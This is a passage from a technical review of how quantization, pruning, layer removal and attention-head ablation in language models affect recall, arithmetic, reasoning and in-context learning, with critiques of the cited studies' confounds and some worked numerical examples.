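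Li and colleagues argue that quantization harms a model's ability to carry out procedures more than its understanding of concepts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first mistake was a slip in calculation or algebra in 14% of the intact model's wrong answers. This rose to 26% for problems that the intact model solved and the 4-bit AWQ copy failed. But these are different sets of problems. The intact model probably understands the concepts in problems it can solve, so a new failure on one of them is more likely to be a slip. SmoothQuant, which stores weights and activations at 8 bits, lowered the model's MATH score by only half a point, yet slips accounted for 28% of its new failures. The increase therefore probably reflects the choice of problems rather than damage from quantization.

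### Comprehension in Bangla

Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared three models with their 8-bit versions on five tests in Bangla (Bengali). They concluded that reading comprehension, where the model answers from a given passage, withstands quantization better than knowledge and reasoning.

Most of the evidence comes from one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B:

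| Test | Guessing | Intact | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 25% | 36.9% | 23.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 44.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25% | 58.4% | 26.8% |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 50% | 64.1% | 49.7% |
| BoolQ (comprehension) | 50% | 53.9% | 50.9% |

The damaged model was at about chance on every test. It lost only 3 points on comprehension because it started only about 4 points above chance, which is a floor effect. The other two models were much better at comprehension, but quantization hardly affected them on any test. Their only loss above 1 point was 2.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU.

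A fall to chance at 8 bits is also suspicious, since Zhou and colleagues' Qwen3 models lost nothing at that precision. Judging by its name, the damaged GPT-OSS file may be a separately fine-tuned version. If so, the comparison mixes the effects of retraining and quantization. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-OSS was the only model they tested in its file format and that nobody has documented which sample text its makers used.

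### How much is difficulty?

Difficulty probably explains much of the gap between commonsense and the other groups. Every commonsense test is multiple-choice, while the knowledge and reasoning groups each include a test with written answers, and correcting for chance does not remove differences in margin. Zhou and colleagues also put ARC-Easy under commonsense and ARC-Challenge under reasoning, although these are the easier and harder parts of one set of science exam questions. Part of the gap between commonsense and reasoning is therefore between easy and hard questions of the same kind.

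In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights kept 95% of its above-chance score on ARC-Easy after 4-bit AWQ quantization, and 85% on ARC-Challenge. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, GPTQ harmed ARC-Easy more than ARC-Challenge, so quantization doesn't always do more harm to the harder questions, even within one exam.

Difficulty doesn't explain the effect of sample text, because the direction of the errors changes while the test questions stay the same. It also doesn't explain why two copies of Llama-2-13B with similar knowledge differ in reasoning. These differences would show that two abilities are separate only if one quantized copy were clearly better at mathematics and worse at factual recall than another copy of the same model, and none of these studies produced such a copy.

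## Removing whole layers, and factual questions against multi-step reasoning

Pruning and quantization damage weights throughout a model but leave every layer in place. Deleting whole layers concentrates the damage at particular depths. Factual knowledge survives this while multi-step reasoning collapses, which seems to reverse the usual finding for weight pruning. If both findings hold, together they look like a double dissociation.

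### Why a model runs with layers missing

Because each layer only adds to the vectors it receives, a model still runs when some layers are missing. If *x*(*n*) is a token's vector when it enters layer *n*, and *f*(*n*) is the contribution that the layer computes from it, then

*x*(*n* + 1) = *x*(*n*) + *f*(*n*),

and deleting the layer removes one term from this running sum.

Removing a layer also changes what the later layers contribute, since each layer computes its contribution from the sum of the earlier ones. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that this should do little harm where the sum changes slowly from layer to layer. They also expected removing early layers to do more harm than removing late ones, because more layers then receive an altered input.

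A layer that changes the sum very little can still be essential. Suppose one number in the vector is 10, layer A adds 0.5, and layer B adds 4 only if its input is above 10.2. The result is 14.5. Without layer A it is 10, so removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers the result by 4.5. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in OLMo, an open model. Layer 16 barely changes the direction of the vectors, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

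### Cutting the deeper layers

Gromov's team tested seven models with 32 to 80 layers. To remove a given number of consecutive layers, they chose the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, usually a deep block that stopped short of the last layer. They then trained the shortened model briefly on web text, a step they called healing, to repair the mismatch at the cut.

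Scores on MMLU stayed nearly flat until a model had lost about 20% (Qwen), 25% (Phi-2), 35% (Mistral-7B) or 45 to 55% (Llama 2) of its layers, and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. After healing, the error in predicting the next word of web text rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, even at the point where MMLU scores dropped.

In Llama 2 70B, GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues, who treated both as reasoning tests, suggested that the early layers are probably critical for storing knowledge and that the deeper ones matter for more complex computations, such as mathematical reasoning.

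Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Llama SLayer 8B*, wanted to know which layers to extend when adding knowledge to a model. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B, and scores on MMLU and ARC fell more when the layer came from the first half. Inserting an extra layer had a similar effect. This fits the idea that early layers hold knowledge, but Gromov's argument about altered inputs predicts the same pattern for any task. Chen and colleagues could not compare this with reasoning, because their altered models scored zero on GSM8K and on a programming test, and they dropped both tests.

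The evidence from HellaSwag has not held up. When Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B, choosing layers by similarity, accuracy fell early on both reasoning tests. They then chose layers by accuracy, repeatedly removing the layer whose removal least reduced accuracy on the task's own training questions. With 22% of the layers gone, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75%, compared with 79% for the intact model. The first two removals hardly lowered GSM8K accuracy, so at least part of its immediate drop under the similarity method came from the choice of layers.

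### One layer at a time

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between mathematics and factual recall. The researchers set the weights of each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to zero, one layer at a time, and tested the models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and closed-book TriviaQA without retraining them.

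Removing certain layers (23 in Qwen, 15 and 18 in Llama) lowered mathematics scores by 60 to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest loss from removing any layer was only 10 to 30%.

Nepal's team repeated this with four versions of each model: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and one distilled from a stronger reasoning model by training on its output. The same layers were critical in all four versions of each model. The later training had raised mathematics scores but apparently left the main dependence on those layers unchanged. Because all eight models come from two base models, they provide only two independent cases.

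The location of the critical layers varies between models:

- Layer 23 is near the end of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, but layers 15 and 18 are in the middle of Llama's 32.
- Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that Qwen3-8B lost up to half of all GSM8K questions or more when they removed layers such as 6, 23 or 35. Layer 35 is the last layer, which Gromov's team advised never to cut from any model.
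- In Falcon-H1, which combines attention with a second mechanism for moving information between tokens, switching off attention in the middle third of the layers cut GSM8K to zero, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). Switching off the second mechanism in the first third cut MMLU from 56.8% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing.

Reasoning therefore depends on more than the deep layers. Song and colleagues reported that mathematics relied on middle and deep layers in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen3-8B, with Qwen's thinking mode on or off. But when they prompted Llama to reason step by step, the largest losses came from removing early and middle layers. They also concluded that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers. Nepal's results suggest that distillation changes the layers' roles less than this, and in Song's tests the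 distilled Llama was still vulnerable in its early and middle layers.

### Reasoning or arithmetic?

The wrong answers in Nepal's study suggest that the critical layers help the models do arithmetic. One problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out that she reads 0.4 pages per minute and that it should divide 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 made similar errors, such as 20/8 = 4.

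Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested arithmetic separately. They gave models 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama caused large losses, roughly where GSM8K scores also dropped. Answer length cannot explain the loss, because the model had to produce just one digit.

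They also considered whether the damaged models were simply writing repetitive or incoherent text. In Qwen and Llama, removing layers around those that mattered most for mathematics and programming left text quality mostly intact. Removing layer 24 made Mistral ramble after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not fall.

Removing layer 23 caused a different kind of failure in programming, where Qwen often left parentheses unbalanced, making the code invalid. Removing a layer had little effect on summarizing news articles unless it disrupted the model's writing in general.

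Retraining only partly restored these skills. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after Shrestha and colleagues pruned it. Training all the remaining weights on the intact model's solutions to other GSM8K problems raised the score to 51.5% at best. Qwen's score fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers, scored only 13% on the one-digit arithmetic test after about 94 billion tokens of further training, compared with 58% for the intact model and about 10% for guessing a digit.

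The single-layer lesions therefore separate arithmetic, and perhaps some other exact skills, from recalling facts, but they do not show that reasoning in general is separate from knowledge. Testing the lesioned models on reasoning without calculation, such as the logical arguments that Kean's team used with healthy adults, would show whether the critical layers matter for more than arithmetic.

### Errors over long answers

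As with quantization, small errors in each step could add up over a long solution. If a lesion lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 98% to 75%, accuracy on a one-step task, such as recalling a name, has a relative loss of 23%. Accuracy on a five-step task falls from 0.98⁵ = 90% to 0.75⁵ = 24%, a relative loss of 74%. Both losses are within the ranges Nepal's team reported, so the same harm to each step could produce the whole gap between TriviaQA and mathematics.

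This explanation doesn't fit the pattern across layers well. If removing any one layer did similar harm to each step, as the fairly even TriviaQA losses suggest, then removing almost any layer should severely reduce mathematical performance, but only a few layers have that effect. Those layers must therefore do something for mathematical steps that they don't do for recall, although the number of steps probably magnifies the loss.

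Longer reasoning does not in itself harm accuracy either. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning roughly doubled the average length of a model's reasoning on GSM8K, from 386 to 799 tokens, but lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. The same model's accuracy fell by 14 points on the harder AIME problems.

Gromov and colleagues tested the effect of answer length by having Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its scores stayed flat as they removed layers, which they took as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter for reasoning rather than for long answers. But the intact model scored only about 43% this way, against about 69% when it answered directly. Its written reasoning was evidently not helping, so damage to that reasoning would not necessarily lower the score.

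If damage only adds random errors, a model that tries a problem many times should eventually solve it. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that, with repeated attempts, two models that had lost half of their experts could solve about as many problems as before. When layers were removed, extra attempts did not always make up the loss within the number of attempts tested. Removing layers may therefore sometimes cause errors too consistent for repeated attempts to fix.

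### The effect of scoring

The scoring method can change which layers seem to matter. Song and colleagues removed the same layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two methods compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. Under these, only the first few layers were critical, which made MMLU look like a knowledge test. The third method required the model to write its answer. Removing middle and deep layers then also caused substantial losses, which made MMLU look more like GSM8K.

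The reverse happened with mathematics. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, removing a single early layer from Llama lowered the score by at most 6 to 8 points, depending on the measure, with no collapse like the one on GSM8K. This may be a floor effect, if the model could do little mathematics without writing out the steps.

A study of undamaged models supports this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers to predict the right option from a model's vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On two sets of factual questions, the classifiers became more accurate through the middle and later layers. On logic and mathematics questions, they did about as well as always choosing the most common option in two of the three models, and only moderately better in the third. Llama, one of the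 two, had apparently not computed the answer in any form that a simple classifier could read.

The contrast held when the researchers swapped the prompt templates for the two kinds of question. Benchmarks also differed in how many of the numbers in the early layers' vectors were close to zero, but much of this difference disappeared when every prompt ended with the word "Answer:". Wang and colleagues removed no layers and describe their results as associations. The classifiers show where an answer becomes readable, which may not be where the model stores the fact.

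Nepal's scoring also favored recall, because a TriviaQA response counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, while a mathematics response needed the right final answer. This probably made TriviaQA look somewhat more robust, but it doesn't easily explain why the mathematics losses were concentrated in particular layers.

### Layer removal against weight pruning

The apparent double dissociation combines the layer results with those of Jin's team, who found that pruned models lost closed-book recall before the ability to use the prompt. The two sides differ in almost every respect:

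| | Weight pruning (Jin and colleagues) | Block of layers (Gromov and colleagues) | Single layers (Nepal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Closed-book questions, written | MMLU, multiple-choice | TriviaQA, written |
| Comparison test | Finding an answer in a passage, learning a rule | GSM8K, HellaSwag | GSM8K, MATH-500 |
| Models | OPT, LLaMA, Pythia | Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral, Phi-2 | Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 |
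| Dose | Up to 90% of weights | From a few layers to most of them | One layer |
| Retraining | None | Brief, on web text | None |

The comparison tests matter most. Finding a name in a passage takes one step and no calculation, so it has little in common with GSM8K. When the tasks are more alike, the two lesions agree:

- **Recall against using a passage.** Weight pruning harmed closed-book recall first. Song's team removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on OpenBookQA with and without supporting evidence. Accuracy also fell further without the evidence.
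- **Mathematics against exam knowledge.** Layer removal harmed GSM8K before MMLU. Von Rad's team found that weight pruning, too, cost models more of their ability on MATH than on MMLU.

Each comparison is a single dissociation, in the same direction for both lesions. The direction reverses only when "reasoning" means GSM8K in one study and reading a passage in the other.

Weight pruning and layer removal may still damage mathematics in different ways. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) pruned reasoning models and tested them on MATH-500 problems that the intact models had solved. Between 50% and 60% sparsity, the share of answers that never ended rose sharply, while the share that ended with a wrong result hardly changed. At 50% sparsity, letting the 7-billion-weight model write four times as much cut unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5% but barely improved accuracy. Many of the additional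 answers it finished must therefore have been wrong, so the model had lost more than the ability to stop.

The clearest missing experiment is to compare TriviaQA and GSM8K under weight pruning and layer removal in the same model. For example, researchers could prune the weights of Llama-3.1-8B until GSM8K fell as far as it does without layer 18. If TriviaQA then fell much further than it does without that layer, a single shared ability could not explain both results. To complete a double dissociation, they would also need a lesion that harmed recall and left mathematics nearly intact. Removing the earliest layers would not work, because Nepal's models could no longer write coherent text without them.

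### A crossover between other abilities

Hinostroza's team did produce copies of one model whose scores cross over, though not on these tasks. They removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B in several ways, without retraining it. One copy lost the parts that mattered least on ARC-Easy's training questions. Another lost the parts that changed their input vectors least on a mixture of eight benchmarks.

| Copy of Llama-3-8B | ARC-Easy (science) | BoolQ (comprehension) | MMLU (exam knowledge) |
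|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 81.0% | 82.0% | 65.1% |
| Chosen to preserve ARC-Easy | 75.0% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| Chosen by vector similarity | 67.0% | 75.5% | 44.1% |

The first copy scores 8 points higher on science questions and the second scores almost 9 points higher on comprehension, while their MMLU scores are about equal. The science and comprehension tests each have more than 2,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences, even though this is the most striking pair among about ten damaged copies. Different amounts of one shared ability cannot produce this pattern.

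It is less certain which abilities the crossover separates. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, and Wang and Bagci found that damaged models can drift towards one answer. The first copy may therefore have become biased towards "yes" or "no" rather than lost its comprehension. Counting how often each copy answered "yes" would help to settle this.

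## Whether abilities gained last with scale are lost first under damage

Larger language models can do things that smaller ones can't, and a model partway through training lacks some abilities it will have at the end. If damage reverses this growth, a model should first lose the abilities it gained last.

### The hypothesis in numbers

To test this, a researcher ranks abilities by the smallest model that has them, or by the training step at which one model acquires them. The researcher then damages a large model and ranks the same abilities by the dose at which each one vanishes. "Having" an ability means passing a fixed criterion, such as 50% correct. The hypothesis is that the two rankings run in opposite directions. Here is an invented example with pruning:

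| Ability | Smallest model that has it (weights) | Rank | Vanishes at sparsity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 0.1 billion | 1 | 80% | 5 |
| Finding a name in a passage | 0.4 billion | 2 | 60% | 3 |
| Naming a capital city | 1 billion | 3 | 70% | 4 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 3 billion | 4 | 30% | 1 |
| Recalling an obscure author | 7 billion | 5 | 40% | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. If *D* is the difference between an ability's two ranks and *n* the number of abilities,

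ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *D*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The squared rank differences are 16, 1, 1, 9 and 9, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. An exact reversal would give −1. Five abilities can be lost in 120 orders, and 8 of these give −0.8 or lower, so unrelated rankings would give a correlation this negative about 7% of the time.

A single shared ability also predicts that tasks will be lost in exactly the reverse of the order in which they were gained. If growth raises the shared ability and damage lowers it, a task that needs a lot of it will appear late and vanish early. A strong negative correlation between the two orders is therefore no evidence that abilities are separate, and the exceptions are more informative. In the example, naming capitals appears later than finding a name in a passage but also survives longer. If repeated runs confirmed this, and if small and large models do the tasks in the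 same way, a single shared ability could not explain both orders.

### Ribot and Jakobson

In 1881 the French psychologist Théodule Ribot proposed that brain disease destroys recent memories before old ones. Consistent with this, people in a 1975 study who had received electroconvulsive therapy for depression forgot television programs from the previous few years but remembered older ones. But people with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of words and objects, often remember recent events better than those from decades ago.

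Ribot's law is about when a person learned something. Developers usually shuffle a language model's training text, so an ability appears late because it needed more training, not because its material came last.

In 1941 the linguist Roman Jakobson claimed that people with aphasia lose speech sounds in the reverse of the order in which children learn them, an idea that became known as the regression hypothesis. Children learn the sounds in a fairly regular order, with *p* and *m* before *f* and *s*. Jakobson argued that the later sounds presuppose the earlier ones, so no patient should lose *p* and keep *f*.

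Aphasic patients' speech errors gave some support to the idea that abilities learned last are lost first, because patients replace difficult sounds with simpler ones more often than the reverse. But in 1974 Jill de Villiers ranked English word endings and small grammatical words by how hard they were for aphasic patients, and the ranking did not match the order in which children learn them. Some patients also lose grammar but keep many nouns, while others speak in fluent sentences with few meaningful words, so no single order of loss can describe both groups.

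### Smaller models trained from scratch

The closest test in language models comes from Jin and colleagues, who also compared OPT models of different sizes. Meta trained each model separately on the same amount of text. The model with 13 billion weights, 57% smaller than the one with 30 billion, scored more than 5% lower in relative terms on both closed-book tests. On the open-book tests, a model with 6.7 billion weights, 78% smaller, scored within 5% of the 30-billion model. Learning a rule from examples held up similarly well in the smaller models. Fact recall therefore depended more on size, and pruning also harmed it first.

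With only two groups of abilities, this reversal would occur by chance half the time if the two rankings were unrelated. The comparison is also coarse because OPT has no model between 13 and 30 billion weights, so recall might tolerate any reduction below 57%. Only the pruning results therefore support the claim in the paper's abstract that cutting a model's size by more than 30% harms recall under "either scaling approach".

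The comparison also shows only how close a smaller model comes to the largest model's score, not when either ability first appears. Much smaller models may recall plenty of facts, and recall may keep improving for longer because there are always more facts to learn. Jin and colleagues propose that storing facts takes many weights and using the prompt takes few, which fits both halves of their study without linking the order in which abilities are lost to the order in which they are learned.

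On the open-book tests, which measure how well a model can use a passage, pruning reached the 5% limit at 50 to 60% sparsity, averaged over four models, while training from scratch allowed a 78% reduction. Unlike a pruned model, which has to work with the weights that remain, a small model can learn to use its weights efficiently.

### When does an ability appear?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term "emergent ability" for an ability that large models have and smaller ones lack. Some of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness often came from how researchers scored the models.

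Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when scored with partial credit.

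The same scoring rule can also produce the reverse-order pattern. If the criterion for having an ability is 50% correct, a model meets it on one-token answers once its per-token accuracy *p* reaches 50%, and on five-token answers once *p* reaches 87%. When damage lowers *p*, the model fails the five-token task below 87% but passes the one-token task until *p* falls below 50%. The task gained last is therefore lost first, although the two tasks differ only in the length of their answers.

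Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small models, with 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. The log-probability of the right answer reached its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. Accuracy was typically between 0 and 15% at that halfway point, so Billa used accuracy to define when a model had acquired a task.

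Choosing accuracy or log-probability as the measure can change the ranking. Suppose accuracy puts one task at step 3,000 and another at step 6,000. If log-probability puts the first at a third of its step count and the second at a fifteenth, they fall at steps 1,000 and 400, and the order reverses.

Ranking tasks by the smallest model that learns them can also fail to separate the tasks. Even Billa's smallest model eventually learned 23 of the 24 task versions, so those 23 would tie for first. The number of training steps needed to learn a task varied much more, from 100 to 56,000 across all the models.

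In 2023 Peiyu Liu and colleagues tested whether quantized LLaMA models kept the emergent abilities of in-context learning, step-by-step reasoning and instruction following. These abilities survived at 4 bits but degraded severely at 2 bits. Zhou's team later found severe degradation at 2 bits in every group of tasks, so it was not specific to emergent abilities.

### The order of learning

Training runs give a more detailed ranking of when abilities appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different group from those behind the two quantization studies, tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 simple tasks, using about 20 copies of each model saved during training. The models learned copying first, followed by simple operations on text, extracting facts from a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple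 world knowledge came next, and multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

The agreement held when a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, but not when the threshold was a share of the model's own best score on the task. A task that peaks at 40% never counts as learned under the first rule but may count as learned early under the second. Liu and colleagues also tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place. Several tasks that involved spelling words backwards stayed near zero throughout training, and models that fail the same tasks automatically rank them the same way. The 0.81 may therefore overstate how closely the models' rankings match on the tasks they did learn.

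Pruned models lose abilities in roughly the reverse of this learning order. Both sets of experiments included Pythia with 12 billion weights. Liu and colleagues found that models learned to extract facts from a passage before they acquired world knowledge, and Jin's team found that pruned Pythia models lost closed-book recall at a lower sparsity than open-book answers. Models learn multi-step arithmetic late in training, and it was among the abilities that von Rad's pruned models lost most severely. Wang and Bagci's capital-city task may be an exception, because it was among the last to fail even though models do not learn world knowledge early.

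Dependence between tasks could also explain part of the reversal. Liu and colleagues built 38 of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", and these mostly appeared after their parts. Damage to either part should ruin the combined task, but the combined task can fail while its parts survive. This is close to Jakobson's reasoning, and it doesn't require the parts to share any mechanisms.

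### Rare material

An ability may also be learned late and lost early because the training text contains few examples of it. Even a small model can easily learn a fact that appears thousands of times, and it may end up preferring the right answer by a wide margin. A fact that appears only a few times takes longer to learn, and the margin may be so narrow that the model loses the fact after light damage. In that case rarity causes both the late learning and the early loss, and the order of learning doesn't cause the order of loss.

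Suppose that, across many abilities, size at appearance and dose at loss correlate at −0.80, while frequency in the training text correlates at −0.90 with the first and 0.90 with the second. After removing what frequency predicts, the remaining correlation is

(−0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) = 0.05.

The reversal has disappeared. A test of the hypothesis therefore needs an estimate of how often the training text contains each ability's material.

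An image-recognition study offers partial support. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several levels of sparsity on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 90% of the weights removed, average accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but in 637 classes accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains. With 30% removed, this happened in only 68 classes, and about 50 would be expected by chance at the test's 5% threshold.

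Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression hurts the "long-tail of less frequent instances". The most affected images were unusual or ambiguous ones, not members of rare classes, since ImageNet's classes have roughly similar numbers of training pictures. These images were hard even for unpruned networks, which got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. People judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Wrong or inadequate labels were also more than twice as common among the affected images.

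The networks lost weights gradually during training, so some may never have learned these images. The results therefore resemble Jin and colleagues' comparison of smaller models as much as they resemble a test of damage to a fully trained model.

### Learning logic before language

Rarity can't explain a difference between models trained on the same text. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained four copies of a model with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of the same web text. Three of the copies were first trained on artificial material, one to predict the next step in formal logical derivations, one to match brackets, and one to learn procedures such as sorting. The study then pruned 40% of the weights with Wanda and tested the models on 17 simple language tasks.

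| First training | Average score, intact | Relative loss at 40% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 87.4% | 14.4% |
| Matching brackets | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| None | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Sorting and similar procedures | 76.8% | 31.6% |

The logic model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model with no initial training. It also withstood pruning best. Cheng and colleagues suggest that learning logic made the model's internal organization more compact, so that its vectors varied along fewer directions.

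Wider margins would also explain the table, and more simply, because they would produce the same pattern, in which models that scored higher when intact lost a smaller share. Pruning an earlier copy of the logic model, saved when it also scored about 77%, could separate the two explanations. The differences are also uncertain because each row comes from a single training run. Ten of the 17 tasks have 26 questions or fewer, and one has a single question. If all tasks count equally, that question alone can move the average by 6 points, nearly the whole gap between the top two models.

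Cheng and colleagues recorded when tasks appeared in these models and then damaged the same models, which makes a direct test possible. However, they report the pruning results as averages over four groups of tasks, which hides the order in which individual tasks fail. Ranking individual tasks by when they appeared and when they failed would give a correlation for each model. Repeating this with quantization and layer removal would be a stronger test, because each model has only one order of learning. If arithmetic fails before recall under one kind of damage and after it under another, at most one of those orders can be the reverse of the order of learning.

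## Ablating single attention heads

Pruning, quantization and layer removal change thousands or millions of weights at once, so they reveal little about which parts of a model an ability depends on. Ablating attention heads is more precise. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 1,024 heads, and researchers can switch off only the few that seem to do a particular job.

### What one head computes

A head uses its weights to turn each token's vector into three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value. In Llama 2 7B these have 128 numbers each instead of 4,096. Roughly, the query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what a token can be found by, and the value encodes what the head will copy from it. To update one token, the head takes four steps:

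1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. Each of those tokens gets a score, which is high if its key matches the query.
2. It turns the scores into percentages. If *s*(*j*) is the score of token *j*, its share is e^*s*(*j*) divided by the sum of e^*s* over all the tokens.
3. It averages the values, using these percentages as weights.
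4. It converts the average back into 4,096 numbers and adds them to the token's vector.

The first two steps determine where the head reads, and the last two determine what it writes. A researcher can interfere with either pair. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) notes that a head can still write something after a researcher blocks part of its attention, so removing its output is the stricter lesion.

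### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the prompt. After "A B … A", it makes "B" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The table shows what the induction head does when it updates the last token of the prompt "Dr Okafor phoned Dr", with one token per word.

| Position | Token | Note from the earlier head | Score | Attention |
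|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr | none | 0 | 1.7% |
| 2 | Okafor | follows "Dr" | 4 | 94.8% |
| 3 | phoned | follows "Okafor" | 0 | 1.7% |
| 4 | Dr | follows "phoned" | 0 | 1.7% |

When "Dr" appears again after an earlier "Dr Okafor", the query at the second "Dr" matches the key at "Okafor", because that key marks a position that follows "Dr". The head then copies "Okafor", making it a likely next word. Induction heads do this for any tokens, including random ones, so researchers find them by repeating a random sequence and measuring how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time.

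Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ran more than 50,000 ablations, one head at a time, in models with up to six layers. They measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. Loss usually falls as a text goes on, because the model has more context to use, so they measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of this difference came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues called the evidence only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers, and they did not ablate heads in their larger models.

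Olsson and colleagues tested no second ability. Oddly, ablating most other heads increased their measure. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or by copying from the context, so if damage impairs the first route, copying has more left to contribute.

Newer models depend on more than a handful of induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, which removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit the models got from repeated text. Ablating a group of 184 of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads, where induction heads were concentrated, removed all of that benefit. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, which multiplies perplexity by about 120. A model that damaged can hardly do anything, so the ablation is not specific to copying.

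*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed every induction head and tested whether models could still learn the structure of artificial sequences from the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm.

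### Function-vector heads against induction heads

A few examples in a prompt can define a task. After "hot → cold, big → small, early →", a capable model will answer "late". Some heads carry a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. If a researcher adds this vector to the model's computation on a prompt with no useful examples, the model often still does the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts for one task, such as antonyms. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher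 the head's score. They chose the heads on 26 tasks and tested the lesions on 19 others.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. However, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90% of the other heads, so ablating one kind tends to ablate some of the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads.

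With this precaution, ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on the tasks with examples. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Olsson's measure is the gap in loss between early and late tokens. By this measure, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew.

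This looks like a double dissociation with a crossover, because each lesion does more harm on one of the two measures. But the second measure subtracts one loss from another, which can hide damage. Here is an invented example:

| Copy of the model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Without induction heads | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

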